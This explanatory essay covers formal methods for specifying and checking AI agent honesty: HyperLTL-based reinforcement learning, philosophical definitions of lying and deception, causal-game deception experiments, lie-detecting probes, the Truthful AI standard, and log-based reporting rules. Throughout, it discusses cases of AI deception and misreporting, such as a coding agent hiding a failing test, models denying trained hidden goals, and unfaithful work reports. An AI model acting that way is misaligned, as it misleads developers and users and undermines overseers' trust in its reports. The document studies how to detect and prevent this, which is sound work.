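HypRL, a method by Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour (2025), in *HYPRL*, trains policies on HyperLTL formulas. It assigns each trace variable to a different agent, and in the experiments the agents act together in the same environment. In one example, a firefighter and a medic move on a 3 × 3 grid. With one fire and one victim, a simplified version of their formula is

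∀t ∃t′ [F extinguished(t) ∧ F rescued(t′) ∧ G(distance(t, t′) < 3) ∧ (¬in_fire(t′) U extinguished(t))],

where t is the firefighter's trace and t′ the medic's. The medic must stay within two cells of the firefighter and out of the fire until it has been put out. Training has three parts:

1. **Quantifiers.** The program replaces "there exists t′" with a function that produces t′ from t, called a Skolem function. In arithmetic, f(x) = x + 1 does this for "for every x there exists a larger y". Here the function becomes a policy for the medic that responds to what the firefighter has done so far.
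2. **Graded satisfaction.** The program pairs the two traces step by step and computes the formula's robustness as in signal temporal logic. Suppose the agents have been 0, 1 and 2 cells apart. The distance rule then has a robustness of 3 − 2 = 1. If the firefighter has been 4, 3 and 2 cells from the fire, "reach the fire" has a robustness of 1 − 2 = −1, and so do the two requirements together.
3. **Reward.** After every step, the robustness of the traces so far is the reward, and a standard algorithm trains the policies. If the firefighter moves one cell closer to the fire, the value in the example rises from −1 to 0.

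In the experiments, the researchers derived the robustness functions from the formulas by hand.

Hsu and colleagues present a proof that the resulting policies maximise the probability of satisfying the formula. But the policy with the highest expected robustness isn't always the one most likely to satisfy the formula. For example, a policy that satisfies it in 90% of runs with a robustness of 1 and violates it in the rest with a robustness of −20 averages −1.1. That is lower than the average for a policy that violates the formula in every run with a robustness of −1.

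The first experiment used four grid maps, on which two agents had to reach their goals without colliding. The table gives averages over ten training runs:

| Map | Steps, no shield | Steps, shield | Steps, HypRL | Collisions, no shield | Collisions, shield | Collisions, HypRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 27.95 | 17.4 | 7.58 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Pentagon | 36.46 | 75.2 | 11.90 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.53 |
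| SUNY | 11.99 | 11.50 | 12.48 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| MIT | 41.28 | 33.46 | 23.20 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

HypRL found much shorter routes than the shielded agents on three maps. On two of those maps, however, its agents collided, on average slightly more often than agents that used neither HypRL nor shielding. The formula explicitly forbade collisions, but as with restraining bolts, the reward didn't guarantee compliance.

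In the rescue task on a 3 × 3 grid, HypRL's medic needed 144 steps to save the victims, compared with 787 for the standard algorithm PPO with a hand-written reward. On a 5 × 5 grid, HypRL needed 8,058 steps and PPO didn't finish within 10,000, but in the appendix, PPO with a different hand-written reward needed only 7,058. In another task, two agents had to collect treasure quickly. HypRL did better in three of four comparisons, but PPO trained for 1,000 episodes reached the highest target in 40 steps, while HypRL took 184.

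Another experiment tested fairness between two agents sharing a resource, using a formula that limited the difference between their shares. By the end of training, each agent got 40 to 45 units per episode, out of a best possible 50. This shows equal treatment within a run, but not whether an agent would have got a different share if its traits had been different.

### Agents that see only part of the environment

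HypRL needs a central program with access to all the information. *HyPOLE* (Rafieioskouei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) needs this access only during training. Afterwards, each agent acts on its own observations and uses a neural network to predict what the others have done.

Researchers tested HyPOLE on simulated wildfires and on battles in the video game StarCraft II. On one of the hardest battle maps, where the formula required agents to hold a narrow passage, the median win rate reached about 60%, compared with less than 5% for the same algorithm with the usual reward. In one wildfire scenario, agents settled on a good policy after about 500,000 training steps with a "there exists another" formula and after 800,000 with the "for all pairs" version. Without the part of a battle formula that encouraged shooting, agents won almost no games.

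Neither HypRL nor HyPOLE has been tested on a secrecy rule, and both would need a change. They learn a separate policy for each trace variable, so one policy could learn to advise Ben when Ann has reserved cameras and another when she hasn't. Training the shop's agent would require generating both traces from the same policy, run once with the reservation and once without, and basing the reward on how closely the two sets of advice agree.

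## Non-deception

A shop that wants an honest agent might start with the formula

G(asserts_p → p),

where *asserts_p* is true at every step at which the agent states p. Suppose p is "the camera is in stock". The agent looks in the database, finds one camera left and tells the customer so. Nobody has noticed that a thief took the camera an hour ago, so the agent violates the formula by making an honest mistake.

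The formula also permits statements that are true but misleading. Another customer asks whether buyers have had trouble with the camera's shutter. Thirty buyers returned the camera last month because of shutter trouble, but the agent answers only that the camera's average rating is 4.6 stars out of 5. This is correct, so the agent complies with the formula, even though the customer now wrongly believes that the shutter is reliable.

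### Definitions of lying and deceiving

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) breaks the traditional definition of lying into four conditions. The speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. The statement doesn't have to be false. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner lies to his guards by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, but the comrade happens to be there.

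On the traditional definition, to deceive is to intentionally give someone a belief that one knows or believes to be false. Unlike lying, deceiving requires success. It doesn't require a false statement. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She truthfully replies that he has been ill for two weeks, but she went out with him the night before. Deceiving doesn't require any statement at all, since a person can deceive a thief by packing a bag as if for a holiday.

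The obvious formula agrees with the traditional definition of lying in only two of the following four cases, and with that of deceiving in only one:

| Case | Formula | Lie? | Deception? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reports a stolen camera as in stock | Violated | No | No |
| The agent mentions only the rating, in order to hide the returns, and the customer is reassured | Satisfied | No | Yes |
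| Sartre's prisoner names the cemetery | Satisfied | Yes | No |
| The agent invents a deadline for a discount, but the customer doesn't believe it | Violated | Yes | No |

Philosophers dispute most of these conditions. Some think that a liar need not intend to deceive. Their example is a student who falsely tells the dean that he didn't cheat, but doesn't care whether the dean believes him, because the dean punishes only students who confess. Others count an unqualified statement as a lie if the speaker has no idea whether it is true. That matters for agents, which can claim that tests pass without having run any. Philosophers also disagree about whether leaving someone's false belief uncorrected deceives them. A designer has to settle these questions before writing a rule, and almost every answer refers to what the speaker believes or intends.

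### Deception in a causal game

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, tested a definition that Ward had developed earlier with other colleagues. It applies to structural causal games, which are diagrams of chance events, decisions and payoffs, with arrows from causes to effects. A speaker S deceives a hearer T about a proposition φ if

1. S intentionally causes T's decision,
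2. T believes φ, and φ is false, and
3. S does not believe φ.

The definition bases belief and intention on behaviour. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false. An agent intends an outcome if some other policy would be at least as good for the agent were that outcome guaranteed anyway.

In their first game, S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. S knows which it is, but T doesn't. S either defends its position or retreats, and T sees this and decides whether to attack. T wants to attack only a weak S. S gets 2 for not being attacked, plus 1 for doing what suits its type, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. Suppose that T attacks exactly when S retreats. S's payoffs are then:

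| S's policy | If strong | If weak | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 3 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Honest: defend if strong, retreat if weak | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Honest, if T were certain not to attack | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

S does best by always defending. T's policy is also the best reply, since an S that defends is strong nine times out of ten.

Suppose S is weak and defends. T holds back, as it would if it had seen that S was strong, and it would have attacked if it had seen that S was weak. By the definition, T falsely believes that S is strong. S intends T to hold back, because the honest policy would be worth 3.0 instead of 2.9 if T were certain to hold back anyway. S does not believe that it is strong, because it would defend no matter what it observed. All three conditions hold, so S deceives T.

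By the same reasoning, S doesn't believe that it is weak, even though it has observed its own weakness. The behavioural definition of belief is therefore much narrower than the everyday one, but it covers misleading truths because it doesn't mention statements.

Sahbane and colleagues compared two ways of preventing deception. The first, called path-specific objectives, removes the arrow from S's decision to T's during training, so that S gains nothing by influencing T. The second is a shield that tests each new policy in every possible situation and rejects it if it is deceptive. S learned to always defend when neither method was used, but either one led it to learn the honest policy, which lowers its average reward by 0.1 per game.

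In the second game, S tells T a number from 0 to 2, and T bets on the true number. S usually gains when T wins the bet, but in a tenth of the rounds it gains more if T bets on a particular wrong number. Without protection, S misreported the number in those rounds, and trusting S was still T's best strategy. The shield made S report correctly every time. Removing the arrow left S with nothing to learn, because S could gain only by influencing T. As a result, T could do no better than guess.

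These were small experiments to show that the idea works. Each game has a single step, T's policy is fixed, and the shield must be given a safe policy to start from and a description of what T would do in every situation. To judge the answer about the shutter in this way, the shop would have to know whether the customer would still have bought the camera if she had heard about the returns.

### Two agents with the same trace

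Suppose a coding agent runs some tests, edits a file, runs the tests again and tells the developer that all of them pass. The second run printed 3,000 lines, and one of them reports a failure. Ada, one such agent, took in that line and hid it. Bo, another, overlooked it and relied on the result of the first run. Both produce the trace

{green}, {edited}, {red}, {claims_pass},

where *green* means that a test run passed and *red* that it failed. No formula over these labels can separate the lie from the mistake:

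1. The truth of a formula depends only on the trace. Ada and Bo have the same trace, so every formula gives them the same verdict, and so does every automaton, reward machine or shield that reads these labels.
2. Ada lied and Bo didn't. A formula that was true exactly when an agent hadn't lied would have to give them different verdicts, so no such formula exists.
3. A designer can add the label *believes_pass* and write G(claims_pass → believes_pass). Ada violates this formula and Bo satisfies it. But now the labelling function has to find out what an agent believes, and the two transcripts are word for word the same.
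4. Belief isn't enough for the traditional definitions. An agent that knows about the failure may write "all tests pass" as an example of a bad report. Whether it wants the developer to believe the sentence depends on what it would have written in other circumstances. One run doesn't contain that information, so the designer needs a causal model or more runs.
5. Whether Ada deceived anyone depends on the developer. If he had already seen the failure on his own screen, Ada lied without deceiving him, and nothing in the agent's record would be different.

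Rules that compare several runs, such as those in HyperLTL, can help distinguish Ada from Bo. If the failure appeared in the first line of the output, Bo would report it and Ada would still hide it, so the two agents have different sets of possible traces. But a more careful liar could hide only the failures that Bo would have missed, and its traces would then match Bo's in every run.

False reports of this kind are common. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with the records of the work, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. In one session, an agent said that its change ensured that certain database tables would exist. It had made the change, but its code discarded every command that would have created a table. The study classified claims by whether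 the records supported them, so the 37% figure doesn't distinguish lies from mistakes.

### Logics of knowledge and belief

Epistemic logic adds an operator K to ordinary logic, where K φ means that the agent knows φ. Its formulas describe a Kripke structure, a network of possible situations with a link between any two that the agent cannot tell apart. K φ is true in a situation if φ is true in every situation linked to it. Combined with temporal operators, this gives the rule

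G(claims_pass → ¬K ¬pass),

which forbids the agent to claim that the tests pass when it knows that they don't. *Logic-Driven Semantic Communication for Resilient Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a language of this kind, with operators for both knowledge and belief and with time limits on "always".

The rule doesn't contradict the argument about Ada and Bo, because the truth of K ¬pass depends on other possible runs as well as the actual one. It also depends on what counts as the agent's memory. In a hand-written program with a variable called *last_result*, that variable clearly counts. If it holds "green", the agent can't distinguish its situation from one in which the tests still pass, so it doesn't know about the failure. *Logic Column 19* (2007), a survey of programs that check such formulas, mentions a method that replaces knowledge operators with propositions about the agent's local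 state, leaving an ordinary temporal formula.

A language model has no such variable. If its memory is the whole transcript, both agents know about the failure, because the transcript contains it. The logic also assumes perfect reasoning, so an agent that has read a 600-digit number knows its prime factors. Bo overlooked something in its transcript, and this kind of logic can't represent that mistake.

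*The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (2011) models truth-telling, lying and bluffing as actions that change what the hearer believes. A truth-teller believes what it says, a liar believes the opposite, and a bluffer believes neither. Ada is therefore lying, Bo is telling the truth as it sees it, and an agent that hasn't run the tests is bluffing. The scheme deliberately leaves out the speaker's intentions and assumes that everyone is fully rational. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) points out that logics that include intention usually take it as given. The designer then has to specify what the agent intends before using the logic to draw conclusions from it.

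### Estimating belief from a model's internals

The labelling function can use a probe instead of the transcript. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. If a probe could detect that Ada had registered the failure, it could supply the value of *believes_pass*, and an ordinary formula would then be enough to check for deception.

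In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on up to about 153,000 transcripts to detect statements that a model believes to be false. One of their tests closely resembles the case of Ada and Bo. Two models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one had been trained to pursue it. The researchers removed the models' reasoning so that the transcripts looked alike. When comparing a false denial with an honest one, the probe scored the false one higher 99.5% of the time. At a fixed threshold, it caught 94% of the false denials and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest ones.

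This is strong evidence that a model's internals can contain information about a lie that its words don't. Results varied more across all eight models with hidden goals, with the corresponding figure above 90% for five, 81% and 83% for two, and 63% for the last. Asking the model whether it had answered truthfully, and comparing the probabilities it gave to the two possible replies, worked about as well as the probe on a typical model. With a 3% false-alarm rate, false alarms would also accumulate over a long conversation.

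It is harder to know what the probe should have found. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe was probably right about the model on which it scored 63%, and that this model didn't believe it had the goal in that context. They cite results from a second tool for reading activations, and the probe's score of 93% once the transcript included an example of the hidden behaviour. But if a low score can mean either that the probe failed or that the model lacked the belief, we cannot judge the probe by its score alone.

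They count a model as believing something if any one of three conditions holds:

- The conversation contains clear evidence for it, such as the output of a tool.
- The model says so when nothing gives it a reason to say otherwise.
- It could not have done well in training without learning it.

The first condition is a problem for the coding example because Bo's transcript contains a tool output that shows the failure. If that one line in 3,000 counts as clear evidence, then under this condition Bo believes that the tests fail, and its report is a knowing falsehood like Ada's. Most of the probes' training data rests on this condition, so it is unclear whether they would separate an agent that hid a failure from one that overlooked it. Hollinsworth and colleagues also do not try to detect misleading truths or the intention to deceive.

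A model's beliefs can depend on the situation. One model secretly steered paying business customers towards a certain cloud provider but behaved normally with users of the free service. It told both groups that it had no such goal. The probe flagged 94% of these denials to business customers and 2% of those to free users, perhaps because the model did not have the goal when it talked to free users. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that beliefs also change while a model reasons. A label for belief therefore has to specify a moment, since a model that reasons its way to a false claim may believe it by the time it writes its report.

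A probe trained only for accuracy may have picked up something that merely goes along with truth in its training data, such as how widely people accept a statement, so accuracy on test data isn't enough to show that it measures belief. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) summarises four standards by the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein. The probe's readings should be correct where the model ought to know the answer, consistent with one another, and obtained in the same way for every topic. What the probe measures should also influence what the model says.

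### Testing what the agent would have done

Ward and colleagues propose a test of intention that needs no access to a model's internals. The tester guarantees an outcome and observes whether the agent changes its behaviour. If it does, the outcome was part of the reason for its original behaviour.

This test was tried on GPT-4. A user wrote that he might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call the emergency number and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was already on its way, it recommended the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4's first answer was intended to get him an ambulance.

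Another case shows how the test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive from French into English, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text so that the user would learn to make explosives. A likelier explanation is that the extra sentence made the request look dangerous. The tester meant to change only what the user knew, but the sentence also changed what GPT-4 could infer about him.

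For the coding agents, the tester could add a message saying that the developer will accept the work whatever the report says. If Ada then mentions the failure, Ada probably hid it before to get the work accepted. Bo would still report that the tests pass. But Ada might instead conclude from the message that the developer isn't interested in tests, and keep hiding the failure for that different reason.

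Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give further reasons for caution. If we know what an agent wants and what it does, we can often work out what it believes. We can usually guess what an animal wants, but a language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain, so the same behaviour fits many explanations. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may simply be reacting to the name, without any view about what Alice will believe.

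Changing the prompt can also change the belief the tester is trying to measure. When Smith and colleagues told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini say anything else and concluded that it had probably come to believe the claim. In other tests, Gemini seemed to be acting. When told it was a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President, it assured him that all was well, but it wrote the scene like a novel, with descriptions of its own posture. After prompts of this type, it nearly always dropped the role when asked to stop.

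Smith and colleagues suggest that agents with tools may be easier to judge than chatbots, because their actions can contradict their words. An agent that deletes a failing test and then reports that all tests pass has left evidence that it knew about the failure. A program can search the record of the agent's actions and reports for that sequence.

### Truthfulness instead of honesty

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, propose to leave belief and intention out of the standard altogether. They distinguish three properties of an AI system:

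- Truthful: ∀S (states(S) → true(S))
- Honest: ∀S (states(S) → believes(S))
- Undeluded: ∀S (believes(S) → true(S))

A system that is honest and has accurate beliefs is also truthful. Evans and colleagues recommend truthfulness as the standard because outsiders can check a statement against the world more easily than against the system's beliefs.

A strict truthfulness rule is again the obvious formula, but the agent that reported the stolen camera would violate it. *Truthful AI* therefore forbids only negligent falsehoods. A statement is a negligent falsehood if it is unacceptably likely to be false and an AI system could reasonably have been expected to recognise this, given the information it had and what other systems of its time can do. The agent could not have known about the theft, so it wasn't negligent. Ada and Bo were both negligent, assuming that a typical coding agent would have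 found the failure. The standard deliberately treats them alike because the developer is equally misinformed in both cases.

A standard of honesty alone would also have a loophole. If training rewards an agent for claiming success and penalises it only for claims it doesn't believe, the agent can do well by acquiring false beliefs, a strategy Evans and colleagues call strategic delusion. A coding agent might learn not to read test output to the end. A similar problem arises when several agents share the work. If one agent runs the tests and passes a flattering summary to another, which reports to the developer, the second agent may believe its false report. A standard of truthfulness applies to the system as a whole, so whoever developed the system remains responsible.

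A program still can't detect negligence from the trace alone. Somebody has to decide how much risk of falsehood is acceptable in a statement, and what a competent system would have noticed. Evans and colleagues discuss institutions that could make these judgments and warn that political interests might capture them. Agents could also meet the standard by hedging everything they say, although users would probably find that irritating.

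The standard deliberately ignores how listeners interpret a statement, so the answer about the camera's rating would pass. To catch such cases, Evans and colleagues suggest follow-up questions, such as "Is there anything about the shutter that might change my mind?" If the agent says no, its answer is false, and someone can check it against the record of returns. This works only if the customer thinks to ask or a program sends the agent the question automatically.

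### Reporting rules that a program can check

A shop or a developer can write substitutes for a rule against deception to cover an agent's claims about test results, file changes and payments, because these leave records. The three examples below are in pure-past LTL.

**Recent evidence.** The agent may claim that the tests pass only if a run has passed, with no edit and no failed run since:

H(claims_pass → ((¬edited ∧ ¬red) S green)).

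**Full disclosure.** If a test has failed and not passed since, the agent must report this before it finishes. There is one formula for each test i:

H((finished ∧ (¬passedᵢ S failedᵢ)) → (¬passedᵢ S reportedᵢ)).

The agent may claim to have done something only if the log records it. The earlier rule H(claimed_refund → O refunded) enforces this for refunds, and other kinds of claim need their own formulas.

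| Rule | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Recent evidence | Ada, Bo, and agents that ran no tests | Claims based on tests that check too little, or that the agent has weakened |
| Full disclosure | Silence about failures, and misleading truths such as "47 tests pass" when three fail | Tests that the agent never ran, and reports that mention a failure where nobody will notice it |
| No contradiction of the log | Invented refunds, bookings and test runs | Claims about anything that the log doesn't record, misleading truths, and errors in the log itself |

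Some of the rules cover cases that others miss. An agent can satisfy the disclosure rule by not running any tests, but then the rules don't let it claim that the tests pass. A further rule can forbid it to finish without a complete test run after its last edit.

Claims in an agent's messages are harder to label than its actions. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) counts an agent as claiming success if it reports success in one of its last three messages and does not hedge in the final one. By this rule, agents passed their last test run and then claimed success in 61.3% of first attempts. A second program, written independently from the same rules, gave 56.3%.

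The agent must also be unable to alter the record. In *Truthgate* (2026), the host computer reruns the original tests and logs every file change, so the agent gains nothing by editing the tests. If the agent says it has finished after seeing tests fail or editing them, the system checks whether its report admits this. In 36 attempts at impossible tasks, a small model never hid a failure. When instructed to say if the tests couldn't all pass, it reported the failure in all 12 runs. Without that instruction, it said it had finished in 4 of 12 runs but still disclosed the problem. The tasks were simple, and a language model decided what counted as disclosure.

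*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) uses counts and fixed lists of phrases to compare what coding agents did with what they said. Most of the 14 configurations never reported a job as done after taking a shortcut. They differed much more when a user insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted. In six such exchanges, two configurations went along every time without mentioning the contradiction, and four never did. A rule about test results would not have caught this omission, because the false claim came from the user.

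A language model can check the claims that no fixed rule covers by comparing the whole report with the record. FaithDetector, which Yang and colleagues built with GPT-6 Astra, looks for four types of problem, including overstated success and misreported observations. It scored 93% on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, about 13 points more than the same model scored when just asked to find unfaithful claims. If it had found the failing line, it would have flagged both Ada and Bo, which is enough for a developer who only wants to know whether to trust the report.

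### Promises, fairness and consent

Promise-keeping is easier to encode than honesty. If the shop's agent promises a refund within five days, the record shows whether the customer got it in time. The formula needs exceptions, such as when the customer releases the agent from its promise or a bank refuses the payment, but designers can write those. A promise the agent never meant to keep is a kind of lie, and no trace reveals the lie when the agent makes the promise. If a supervisor then forces the agent to pay, the formula is still satisfied, which is good enough for most customers.

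Fairness is hard to encode for a different reason. A rule against treating applicants differently because of their religion requires comparing runs but not modelling anyone's beliefs, so a tester can look for violations with paired inputs. Intention matters only for some complaints, such as a claim that a lender chose to consider postcodes because they would exclude a certain group. Two lenders with the same lending rule would treat any given applicant the same way, whatever their reasons for adopting it.

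Respect for consent lies between the two. The record can show that a customer agreed before the agent shared her details, and that she hasn't withdrawn her agreement since. Whether she understood what she was agreeing to is a question about her beliefs, as with the hearer in a case of deception. An agent could tell her, truthfully, that sharing her details will bring her special offers, and not mention that the other company will telephone her every week. If she then presses the button, the agent satisfies H(shared → O consented), though it obtained her consent by misleading her. The shop can add the rule

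H(consented → O terms_shown),

which ensures that the full terms have appeared on her screen. Like the line in Bo's test output, they may still have gone unread.
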